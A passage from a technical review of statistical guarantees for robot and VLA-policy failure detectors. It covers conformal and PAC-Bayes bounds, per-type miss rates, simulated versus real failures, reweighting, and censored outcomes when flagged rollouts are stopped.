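2. For each candidate, assume that it violates the false-alarm target $\alpha$ or the early-detection target $\beta$, and compute how surprising the calibration data would then be.
3. Accept a candidate only if the data would be very surprising.
4. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one with the highest early detection rate. If there are none, report that the targets cannot be certified.

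Step 2 uses two p-values. Let $k_s$ be the number of the $n_s$ calibration successes with an alarm, and $k_f$ the number of the $n_f$ calibration failures without an alarm in time. If $\text{Bin}(n, p)$ is the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability $p$, the p-values are

$$p_s = P\big(\text{Bin}(n_s, \alpha) \le k_s\big), \qquad p_f = P\big(\text{Bin}(n_f, 1-\beta) \le k_f\big).$$

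The larger of the two counts, because the threshold has to meet both targets.

Very low thresholds miss the false-alarm target and very high ones miss the detection target, so thresholds that meet both lie somewhere in the middle of the list. VLA-TuG runs 40 searches from different places in the list, each moving upward and accepting thresholds until one fails the test. A search can accept a threshold that misses a target only if the first such threshold it tests passes by chance. VLA-TuG limits that chance to 0.25% per search, or at most 10% across all 40. With 90% confidence, every accepted threshold therefore meets both targets.

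The test is strict when calibration sets are small. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. With 66 successes and a 10% false-alarm target, a threshold with no false alarms has a p-value of 0.1% and passes, while a threshold with one false alarm has a p-value of 0.8% and fails. With 90 successes, a threshold can have at most one false alarm and still pass.

The researchers made 14 runs with different divisions of the tasks. For each false-alarm target, they looked for the highest early-detection target that the method could certify in at least half the runs.

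| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | False-alarm target held on new tasks | Early-detection target held on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

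Every certified run met both targets on new rollouts of the known tasks. But the targets are modest, and a detector certified at the 20% level may still miss, or catch too late, up to 65% of failures.

The last two columns describe tasks that were absent from training and calibration, where exchangeability fails, so the percentages are only observations, not guarantees. The researchers also set thresholds by the ordinary success-only method. At targets from 15% to 50%, these thresholds stayed within the false-alarm target on new tasks in at most 21% of runs. Part of the large gap between the two methods comes from how they were compared. The ordinary method always returns a threshold, so its figure covers all 14 runs, whereas the certified figure covers only the runs in which the detector separated failures well enough to be certified. The certified thresholds also raised fewer false alarms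 than the target allowed, flagging 5% of successes on known tasks at the 15% target. Only the eight runs that held out a whole skill, such as pushing a button, used different new tasks each time.

The ability to refuse is useful because a builder learns before deployment that the detector cannot support the requested rates, and can then improve the score or collect more data.

For a single constant threshold, a simpler method uses the data more efficiently. Raising the threshold never adds alarms, on successes or on failures. The builder can therefore use the successes to find the lowest threshold that meets the false-alarm target with 95% confidence, and the failures to find the highest threshold that meets the miss-rate target with 95% confidence. If the first is no higher than the second, every threshold between them meets both targets with at least 90% confidence. With 66 successes and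 a 10% false-alarm target, this permits two false alarms in the calibration set instead of none. Learn-then-Test also covers detectors with several settings, where the error rates may rise and fall irregularly.

On a physical arm, VLA-TuG had too few successful rollouts to certify anything. The policy failed in 254 of 399 rollouts, and splitting the data left only 12 to 14 successes in each calibration set. Even a threshold that raises no false alarms on 14 successes has a p-value of 0.7% for a 30% false-alarm target, above the 0.25% the test requires. Labeling the failures was cheap. Gemini, a commercial model, watched the videos and marked the time and type of each failure for about one cent per failed rollout.

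### Thousands of simulated failures or 25 flagged flights

Instead of fixing the detector first and calibrating it afterwards, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, certify a detector on the same data that trained it. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which covers a random choice among many networks instead of one fixed network. Before seeing the data, the builder specifies a probability distribution over possible networks, called the prior. Training produces a new distribution, the posterior. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $N$ training rollouts,

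$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $D$ measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A network that had to change a lot to fit the data receives a weaker guarantee.

The error in this formula combines missed failures and false alarms, which is a problem when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues construct an example in which a robot sees only part of what determines its success. Once 87.5% of rollouts succeed, the detector with the fewest total errors never predicts a failure. They therefore prove a second bound that weights the two error rates separately, so the builder can bound the miss rate alone. The number of examples of the rarer outcome limits this bound.

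Their main test used a drone that flies between obstacles and stops if the detector predicts a crash. They trained the prior on 10,000 simulated courses and computed the bound on another 10,000. On ordinary courses, the bound on total error was 12.8%, and the error in new simulations was 10.1%. On harder courses with hidden obstacles, the bound was 15.4% and the error was 12.5%. In 15 real flights on the harder courses, the detector predicted all nine crashes, which on its own is compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%.

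The method needs this much data because of the square root in the formula. At 95% confidence, the formula would add two percentage points to the error at 10,000 rollouts and 22 points at 59, even if training left the prior unchanged ($D = 0$). Farid and colleagues also object to conformal prediction, because many individual thresholds violate the marginal bound and reducing their share is "non-trivial". That is true of the case they study, which needs a lot of data, but for one threshold on a fixed score, the builder can use the formula $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ to reduce the share to any chosen level.

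*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses very few failures. A person watches the robot, in simulation or in recordings, and stops it when it seems unsafe. The method stores the robot's state at each stop and, during later use, raises an alarm if the robot comes within a distance $r$ of any stored state.

To choose $r$, the method measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances, and takes the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. Normally, the data that define a score cannot also be used to set its threshold. Feldman and colleagues prove that they can be for this nearest-neighbour score, so no failures have to be held back. With 25 failures, the lowest miss rate the theorem covers is 1/26, or 3.8%.

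The guarantee extends from single states to whole flights. If the system raised no alarm during a flight that became unsafe, it also raised none when the observer would have stopped the flight. The probability of missing that moment is at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability of raising no alarm during an unsafe flight is also at most $\varepsilon$. The bound also covers alarms that come only after the observer would have stopped the flight, which is treated as the start of the failure.

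In one test, a simulated quadcopter flew toward a goal among obstacles unknown to its controller, and 52% of its flights ended in a collision. With 25 recorded collisions and a target miss rate of 20%, the theorem limits collisions without a warning to about 10% of all flights. In 50 test flights with the warning system, no collision occurred without a warning.

Feldman and colleagues also tried a version whose score uses only safe flights and measures how far the robot is from anything it has safely done before. They still set the threshold on the 25 failures, and the bound on misses still held. However, this version raised false alarms because flights often began far from any recorded safe path. A detector like FAIL-Detect or FIPER could get a bound on misses in the same way, by keeping its score and setting its threshold on labeled failures.

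The guarantee is again marginal. When the researchers repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 30 failures each, the share of failures caught varied around the target between calibration sets, and the spread narrowed with 60 and 120 failures.

### What a pooled bound hides

All these bounds treat failures as one group. If one type of failure makes up a share $p$ of the total, a detector with a certified miss rate of $\varepsilon$ may miss up to $\varepsilon/p$ of that type without breaking the bound. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the detector may miss 10% of a type that makes up half of all failures, 50% of a type that makes up a tenth, and every case of a type that makes up 5% or less.

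VLA-TuG sorts failures into ten types, which occur at very different rates. Among the 1,258 failures on LIBERO-X, 37% involved the wrong object and 1.5% were failed button presses. A calibration set of 100 such failures contains about 1.5 failed presses on average and has a 22% chance of containing none. On the physical arm, 57% of failures were failed grasps, and none involved a button or the wrong destination.

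A builder can certify a miss rate for each failure type separately. The algorithm of Luo and colleagues is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the data into categories and gives each its own guarantee. They use one category for everything unsafe, but a builder can divide it by failure type, compute a threshold for each and use the lowest. Each type then has its own bound, and the hardest type to detect determines the number of false alarms.

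With ten failure types, a marginal 5% bound on each type's miss rate requires 19 failures per type, or 190 in total. To be 95% confident that all ten bounds hold at once, the builder needs 104 per type. At the rate failed presses occur in LIBERO-X, collecting 104 of them would take about 7,000 failures in total.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* reports detection separately for each failure type, with 20 failures per type in each simulated task and 10 in each physical task. If a detector caught all 20 failures of one type, its true miss rate for that type could still be 14%. If it caught all 10, the rate could still be 26%. The paper counts an alarm only if it comes at or after the start of the failure, so its detection rates do not measure early warning.

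The pooled bound also depends on the mix of failures staying the same. The earlier detector catches all 95 dropped parts but none of the five blows to a worker's arm, a miss rate of 5%. If the factory then fits a better gripper that prevents 90 of the drops, half of the remaining ten failures are blows, and the same detector has a miss rate of 50%, even though the robot fails less often.

Some failure types will not be in the calibration set. A type that makes up 1% of failures has a 55% chance of being absent from 59 recorded failures and a 5% chance of being absent from 299. The bound remains valid in those cases, because it allows the detector to miss that 1% entirely. To find out whether the detector misses that type, the builder has to wait for the failure to happen, provoke it or simulate it.

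## Whether simulated or provoked failures can replace real ones

Waiting for real failures provides the kind that occur in use, but it is slow if the robot rarely fails. Provoking or simulating failures is much faster. The rank argument also applies to these failures, but it then bounds the miss rate for new failures produced in the same way, which may differ from those that occur in use.

### Ways to get failures quickly

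The most direct way to provoke failures is to make the task harder. When Xu and colleagues raised the simulated camera by 10 cm while a robot was dropping a can into a bin, one policy's failure rate rose from 2% to 16%. At those rates, collecting the 59 failures needed to certify a 5% miss rate takes about 2,950 attempts with the camera in place and about 370 with it moved. Changing the instruction is even easier. In *SAFECAST*, telling the VLA π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate cut its success rate from above 90% to between 50% and 60%.

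Resetting the scene takes much of the effort of collecting failures on a physical robot, but some robots can do it themselves. Xu and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Yanwei Wang and colleagues, *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, in which a robot reset its own scene and collected about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours. Xu and colleagues still consider the method hard to scale. It also can't be used for failures that the robot can't undo, such as broken glass.

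In a simulator, a builder can insert an error into a successful trajectory. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) makes the gripper close late, close weakly or open at the wrong moment, or shifts the arm's position. *FailSafe* (2025) automates a similar process and produced 2.3 failures for every success. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) changes one factor at a time, so the cause of each failure is known.

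*Recover, Don't Just Continue* also discards failures that nobody could identify from the recorded observations. This suits its purpose of training a model to explain and correct failures. In a calibration set, however, it would remove the failures that a monitor is most likely to miss, so the measured miss rate would be too low. Ten failures made from the same successful trajectory also resemble each other, so they carry less information than ten independent ones. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* divides the original trajectories between training and testing before it creates any failures, which keeps failures made from the same trajectory from appearing in both sets.

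*F4R* (2026) rebuilds real failures in a simulator, varies the conditions around each one and retrains the policy on the results. It weights every rebuilt failure equally, however often it occurs in reality, which gives rare failures enough influence on training. But a detector's miss rate measured on such a set would not be its miss rate in use.

### A different mix of failures

Let $p_k$ be the share of failures that are of type $k$, and $m_k$ the share of that type that the detector misses. The overall miss rate is

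$$m = \sum_k p_k\, m_k.$$

Simulated or provoked failures can differ from real ones in two ways. The mix of failure types can differ, which changes the $p_k$. Failures of the same type can also produce different recordings, and therefore different scores, which changes the $m_k$.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the VLA-TuG paper, shows how much the mix of failure types can differ between the LIBERO-X simulation and a physical arm for GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. The table combines the paper's share for each failure type with invented detection rates of 95% for acting on the wrong object, 60% for failed grasps and 80% for everything else.

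| Failure type | Share in simulation | Share on the real robot | Missed, per 100 simulated failures | Missed, per 100 real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 37.0% | 1.2% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Failed grasp | 9.0% | 56.7% | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| Everything else | 54.0% | 42.1% | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| All failures | 100% | 100% | 16.3 | 31.2 |

The miss rate nearly doubles, from about 16% to about 31%, although the detector is equally good at each type in both settings.

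The tasks also differed, so the simulator is not the only cause. LIBERO-X had 218 varied tasks, while the physical arm had eight, such as closing a drawer or putting a mushroom on a plate, and the researchers had trained the policy further on 510 demonstrations of those eight. The mix of failures also varied between simulations. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, only 1.8% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object, and the same detection rates would give a miss rate of about 22%.

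Separate bounds for each failure type hold under any mix of types, but they require enough failures of every type. Provocation and simulation help most here because they can produce rare types on demand.

### The same failure with a different recording

A failure detector may score a simulated failed grasp differently from a real one. In VLA-TuG's data, failed grasps began on average 12.0 seconds into the rollout in LIBERO-X and 4.7 seconds in on the physical arm. A score that accumulates over the rollout, such as STAC's, would have had much less time to rise before the real failures.

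Inserted errors can also differ from a policy's own errors in the policy's internal activations. If a script opens the gripper, the policy has not made a mistake, and its activations may look the same as in a success until the nut falls. If the policy is about to drop the nut through its own error, its activations might show signs of this earlier. A detector that reads activations could therefore perform differently on the two kinds of drop.

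A small difference between simulated and real failure scores can make a detector miss many more failures. Suppose failure scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold misses 5% of simulated failures. If real failures score half a standard deviation lower, the detector misses 13% of them. If they score a full standard deviation lower, it misses 26%. Recording more simulated failures does not close this gap, because it only makes the estimate for simulated failures more precise.

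*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies world models, networks that predict the consequences of a robot's actions and tend to be too optimistic. To test whether learning from some kinds of inserted error helps with others, the researchers left one kind at a time out of the training data. For a tilted wrist, the model's results improved slightly on one test set and got worse on another. For objects slipping while the robot carried them, the two test sets held only one and six failures, too few to judge. Failures from ordinary policy runs can also be a poor sample, since 61.8% came from two tasks and one task had none.

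### SAFECAST

*SAFECAST* (August 2026) tests whether perturbed rollouts make a failure detector more reliable in changed conditions. It supplements the *SAFE* detector with rollouts from contrast sets, a term from language research for small, controlled changes to test examples.

To vary the visuals in simulation, the researchers added objects that were irrelevant to the task and did not block the robot's path. On the physical robot, they also used cluttered backgrounds, unfamiliar objects and new arrangements. To vary the language, they used ChatGPT 5.1 to reword each instruction without changing its meaning, and some instructions for the physical robot also contained negations or misleading details. The policy then attempted the task again under the new conditions, so its actions and the outcome could differ from the original rollout.

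The training sets excluded rollouts in which the gripper followed almost the same path as in one already collected. In simulation, the training set for π0 originally had 436 successes and 16 failures. The contrast sets added 72 successes and 15 failures, nearly doubling the number of failures with only 87 more rollouts.

The simulated tests used π0 and OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered tasks, with 2,406 rollouts for each policy. π0 succeeded in 64% of its rollouts and OpenVLA in 29%. The physical tests used π0 and π0-FAST on a Franka arm and included new objects, tasks and lighting. π0 needed 20 extra demonstrations to succeed at all on the arm.

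The table gives two numbers for each set-up. The first is the average F1 score over nine settings of $\alpha$ from 10% to 90%. F1 combines detection rate and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate across the same settings.

| Contrast sets used in | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
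| Neither (*SAFE*) | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Training only | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| Calibration only | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.66 |
| Both (*SAFECAST*) | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.67 |
| No detector, every rollout flagged | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.00 | 0.77 / 0.00 |

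Using contrast sets for both purposes improved on *SAFE* in every column. The gain in area was statistically significant for three of the four set-ups. The exception was OpenVLA, which had the largest gain but whose results varied a lot between runs.

Neither measure shows how many failures a detector misses at a usable setting. Averaging over $\alpha$ from 10% to 90% gives thresholds that may flag nine successes in ten as much weight as practical ones. Flagging every rollout also gives a high F1 when most rollouts fail. For π0 on the physical robot, it scored 0.73, higher than any detector. The area is hard to interpret because it depends on the range of false-alarm rates that the nine settings cover. Unlike an ordinary AUROC below 0.5, an area below 0.5 therefore does not mean that a detector is worse than chance.

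The paper also gives results for single settings, which allow a rough estimate of the miss rate. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the full method scored an F1 of 0.24 for π0 on the physical robot, compared with 0.15 for *SAFE*. The score of the flag-everything rule implies that about 58% of the test rollouts failed. With that share, an F1 of 0.24 means that the full method missed roughly 76% to 86% of the failures, depending on how many false alarms it raised.

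Adding contrast sets to the calibration data alone can lower F1 at this setting, from 0.15 to 0.13 for π0 on the physical robot and from 0.86 to 0.81 for OpenVLA. This is probably because successes in cluttered scenes have higher scores and raise the threshold. The higher threshold reduces false alarms in such scenes but also lets more failures go undetected.

*SAFECAST* sets its threshold from successes alone, so the provoked failures do not bound its miss rate. The calibration rollouts for π0 on the physical robot included 49 failures. If the threshold were the lowest score among them, the miss rate would be at most 6% with 95% confidence, provided the failures were independent and future ones came from the same source. Because the score separates failures from successes so poorly, that threshold would probably cause many false alarms.

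Simulation helped more with training the score than with setting the threshold. A detector trained entirely on simulated π0 rollouts, with its threshold set on perturbed rollouts from the physical robot, reached an F1 of 0.52 and an area of 0.41 in physical tests. A detector that used only real data reached 0.48 and 0.23. Both F1 scores were below the 0.73 that flagging everything would give. The result comes from one policy, and the real training set was small.

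Adding changes in lighting, table texture and grammar to the original extra objects and reworded instructions generally worsened results, although the area for π0 improved. The instructions to avoid the plate provoked many failures but did not improve detection overall. The paper acknowledges that its method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes, and that performance may drop for changes outside the contrast sets.

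### Predicting where a policy will fail

Red teaming means searching deliberately for conditions that make a system fail. On a physical robot this takes time and can cause damage, so Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict failures without running the robot in the new conditions. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

1. An image-editing model changes photographs from the start of ordinary rollouts, for example by adding a person beside the table or turning the light blue.
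2. A vision-language model checks four versions of each edit, picks the best one and rejects the photograph if none is accurate.
3. The method measures how far each edited image lies from ordinary ones in the policy's internal representation.
4. It counts an image as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the share of abnormal images under ordinary conditions matches the policy's known failure rate.
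5. The share of edited images that count as abnormal is the predicted failure rate in the new condition.

The researchers tested the predictions in more than 500 physical trials with two grasping policies, both of which succeeded about 65% of the time under ordinary conditions. The twelve changes covered lighting, table colour, objects blocking the view, a person standing nearby and table height. Some results were hard to guess. For one policy, a person close to the table made little difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%.

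For that policy, the predicted failure rates differed from the measured ones by 10 percentage points on average, and for the other policy by 19. The rank correlations between predicted and measured results, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. The measured rates came from about 20 trials per condition, so chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 9 points. That could explain nearly all of the 10-point difference but only about half of the 19-point one.

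The predictions helped improve the policy. The researchers collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to perform worst, then trained it further on these demonstrations. Its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

RoboART cannot supply failures for calibration, because it uses only the first image of each rollout and never produces a failed attempt. But it can show a builder where to run the physical robot. Collecting 59 failures takes about 66 rollouts at a 10% success rate, compared with about 169 at 65%. Failures from one altered table would all have the same cause, however, so the builder would still have to sample other conditions.

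Majumdar and colleagues point out that edited images don't reproduce the shadows that real lighting casts, and that edits to two camera views may be inconsistent. An abnormal image doesn't always lead to a failure, and the method cannot detect changes that don't appear in any camera view, such as an object that looks the same but is heavier.

### Reweighting the collected failures

If the builder knows how the mix of failures in use differs from the collected mix, a weighted form of conformal prediction can correct for it. Each collected failure gets a weight $w_i$, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that kind of failure is in use than in the collection. The threshold is then the highest value $h$ that satisfies

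$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i < h} w_i + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $S_i$ is the highest score of collected failure $i$, $\varepsilon$ is the target miss rate and $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the next failure. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary procedure for failures. The builder doesn't know the type of the next failure in advance, but using the largest possible weight is safe because it only lowers the threshold.

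In the GR00T example, a simulated failed grasp would get a weight of 56.7/9.0, or 6.3, and a simulated wrong-object failure a weight of 0.03. A few heavily weighted failures then determine the threshold. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, measures the loss of information, and would be about 320 for the 1,258 simulated failures.

The weights in this example come from 254 labeled failures on the physical robot. With recordings of those failures, the builder could set the threshold directly, without the simulated ones. Reweighting is more useful when the shares of real failure types come from another source, such as a maintenance log that lists what went wrong but contains no sensor data.

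The correction also assumes that the detector scores a simulated failed grasp like a real one. In general, the information used to compute the weights must fully account for the difference between the two settings. The correction can adjust for failure types occurring in different proportions, but not for failures that look different. It also can't adjust for a type missing from the collection, because there are no examples to weight.

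Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested reweighting on recordings from a physical Franka arm. They used a world model that predicts the next camera image in a compressed form, and set an error limit that should hold for 90% of predictions. The calibration data contained mostly small arm movements and the test data mostly large ones, where the model's errors were larger. When this mismatch was strongest, the limit held for only 55% of the test predictions without reweighting. It held for 91.0% with the correct weights and 90.9% with weights learned by a simple classifier. Reweighting reduced the effective size of the calibration set from 500 points to 73.

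This is good evidence that the method works when its assumption is true. However, Mittal and Gupta created the difference by resampling the same 192 recorded movements, which guaranteed that the relation between a movement and the model's error stayed the same. That relation could change in a real transfer from simulation to hardware.

Their classifier learned the weights by distinguishing calibration movements from test movements, without using any outcomes. Bounding missed failures is harder, because the weights must account for how failures in use differ from collected ones, and unlabeled rollouts from a working robot are mostly successes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) weights each class of data separately and states that this fully restores validity if the ratios are known. In practice they are unknown, so the paper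 approximates them.

### Bounds that grow with the difference

A weaker guarantee needs no weights. A miss is a single event, so its probability can differ by at most the total variation distance $d$ between the collected failures and the real ones:

$$\text{real miss rate} \le \varepsilon + d.$$

This bound covers differences in both the mix and the appearance of failures, but it's often too loose to be useful. In the GR00T example, the shares of the ten failure types alone put $d$ at about 53%. The bound would then allow a detector certified to miss at most 5% of simulated failures to miss 58% or more of real ones. Estimating $d$ also requires real failures.

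The bound is more useful after reweighting, when it has to cover only the errors in the weights. In their strongest test, Mittal and Gupta found that weighting reduced the distance from 64% to 0.9%. This raised the minimum share of predictions for which the error limit was guaranteed to hold from 26% to 89.1%. They calculated these distances exactly from their artificial data. A bound based on how well the classifier had learned, which is closer to what a builder could obtain, guaranteed only 66.5%.

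*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) extends this approach to a threshold's actual error rate. Its bounds depend on the error in the weights and on any change the weights do not capture. The method also gives a probability distribution over each threshold's error rate, so a builder can see how uncertain that rate is.

### Many simulated failures and a few real ones

The safest way to combine simulated and real failures is to train the score and pick the threshold in simulation, then test the finished detector on real failures that were not used in either step. The bound on the miss rate from this test holds however unrealistic the simulator was. A good simulator makes the detector more likely to pass with few false alarms, but it does not reduce the number of real failures needed for the test.

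Prediction-powered inference can reduce that number. It is a statistical method that combines a few accurate measurements with many cheap predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use it to estimate how well a policy performs. They run the policy $n$ times on the physical robot and repeat each run in a simulated copy of the same scene. They also simulate $N$ further scenes. If $Y_i$ is the result of a real run and $f_i$ the result of its simulated copy, the simplest version of the estimate is

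$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the average result in simulation, and the second corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated runs. The resulting confidence interval is valid as long as all the scenes are independent draws from the conditions of interest. An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider but does not invalidate it.

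Badithela and colleagues tested this with a Franka arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. With 60 paired runs and 700 more simulations, its interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160, which reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than 25%. For the VLA π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the method no longer reduced the number of trials. Even unlimited simulation would not remove the uncertainty in the correction term, which depends on the number of real runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to precise manipulation tasks, with simulated scenes reconstructed from images of real ones.

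Both studies estimate a policy's average performance, not a detector's miss rate. A builder could adapt the method by setting $Y_i$ to 1 if the real run fails without an alarm and to 0 otherwise, and defining $f_i$ the same way for its simulated copy. The method would then estimate the share of all rollouts that end in a missed failure, which is $\pi m$ in the residual risk formula.

The method helps least when missed failures are rare. If a robot fails in 1% of rollouts and the detector misses 10% of those failures, one rollout in 1,000 ends in a missed failure. In 60 paired runs, the chance of seeing at least one on the physical robot is about 6%, so the real runs would usually give no information about which failures the simulator gets wrong.

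## What is lost when a flagged robot is stopped

Someone has to see how a rollout ends to label it a success or a failure. Once a detector controls a working robot, each alarm stops the robot or hands control to a person, so nobody sees whether the robot would have failed on its own and the alarm was right. Statisticians call the missing result a censored outcome.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the VLA-TuG paper, includes a demonstration that shows how a correction can hide whether an alarm was right. A robot arm had to put a mushroom on a plate. Without the detector, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table. With the detector on, the score rose above the threshold before the grasp, so the system paused the policy and nudged the wrist camera toward the mushroom. The policy then grasped it. The paper states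 that the grasp failure "would likely happen" without the correction. That is a reasonable guess, but the corrected rollout ended in success, so a script that compares alarms with final outcomes would record a false alarm.

Luo and colleagues define a situation as unsafe if it leads to an unsafe future "in the absence of corrective action". They could apply this definition to recorded traffic because the drivers never received the warnings. If a working system warned a driver who then braked in time, the recording would look safe even though the situation was unsafe.

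### Bail decisions and biopsies

The same gap appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes it for judges who decide on bail. A judge can observe whether a defendant fails to return to court only if that defendant is released. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a prediction program that does well on them may do badly on the others. Similarly, a robot failure detector lets only the rollouts with low scores continue. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a system on data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve.

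*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since Begg and Greenes described a correction for it in 1983. Doctors usually confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy only if a cheaper test looks abnormal, so they rarely discover which patients the test missed.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with a normal scan have a biopsy, so that group probably contains about 50 cancers. Scaling up the abnormal group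 in the same way gives about 67, so the corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

When a flagged robot is stopped, the builder doesn't learn whether it would have failed, and so can't tell how many of the alarms were real. The builder can still count the missed failures exactly, because the unflagged rollouts all finish.

### What the completed rollouts can show

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts. The detector flags 60, and the robot stops each time. The other 940 run to the end, and four of them fail. If $x$ of the 60 stopped rollouts would have failed, then

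$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{4}{4+x}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 60.$$

| Stopped rollouts that would have failed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/4 = 100% | 60/996 = 6.0% | 0% |
| 11 | 4/15 = 27% | 49/985 = 5.0% | 18% |
| 30 | 4/34 = 12% | 30/966 = 3.1% | 50% |
| 60 | 4/64 = 6% | 0/936 = 0% | 100% |

Every row fits the recorded data equally well. A report that counts each alarm as a caught failure presents the last row, the best possible case, as a measurement. Leaving out the stopped rollouts gives the worst case, because the detector missed all four known failures. Running the robot longer doesn't narrow the range, since 100,000 rollouts with the same proportions would give the same limits of 6% and 100%.

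A valid bound on false alarms narrows the range of possible miss rates. If the detector flags at most 5% of successes, at least 11 of the 60 alarms should be real, and the miss rate should be at most 27%. But this calculation ignores chance. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 60 or more of 996 successes about 8% of the time, so the builder can't rule out at 95% confidence that every alarm was false. With ten times as many rollouts in the same proportions, the builder could conclude at the same confidence that about 70 or more of the 600 alarms were real, which limits the miss rate to about 36%.

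*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) describes Backtrack, a system that trains a small network on successes and failures to estimate the probability that a VLA will fail. When the estimate passes a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movements and the policy tries again. In 30,000 simulated rollouts with three policies, only 29 failed without triggering a retreat. Landeg and Tambe point out that this does not establish how often the retreats were necessary. A rollout that succeeds after a retreat might also have succeeded without it.

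### Recalibrating on the rollouts that finished

Censoring also affects later thresholds. Suppose a factory resets its threshold every month, using the successes that finished without an alarm. All of these scored below the old threshold. The new threshold is near the 95th percentile of this group, so it accepts only 95% of the successes that the old threshold accepted. After $k$ calibrations, counting the first, the share of successes that the detector accepts is about

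$$(1-\alpha)^k.$$

| Calibrations, counting the first | Successes flagged, at $\alpha$ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

The figures assume large calibration sets and a robot that does not change. The cause is the same as when a builder removes the highest-scoring successes from a calibration set, except that here the detector removes them. A check on the latest completed successes would show each new threshold flagging the intended 5% of them. The factory would notice more alarms, but if it counted each one as a caught failure, its records would suggest that the robot was getting worse and the detector was working well.

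One fix is to keep every stopped rollout in the calibration set and treat it as a success with a score above all the others. Any real failures among them can only raise the threshold, so the false-alarm bound still holds, but the detector misses more failures. This works only if the detector has stopped fewer than about 5% of the rollouts in the set. In the example it stopped 6%, so the formula would place the threshold among the stopped rollouts, whose highest scores are unknown because a rollout stopped at its first alarm might have scored much higher later.

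Keeping the original threshold also avoids the shrinkage, as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same. The VLA-TuG paper suggests recalibrating during operation, which takes its method less than two milliseconds. However, recalibration would still require outcomes for the rollouts that the detector interrupted.

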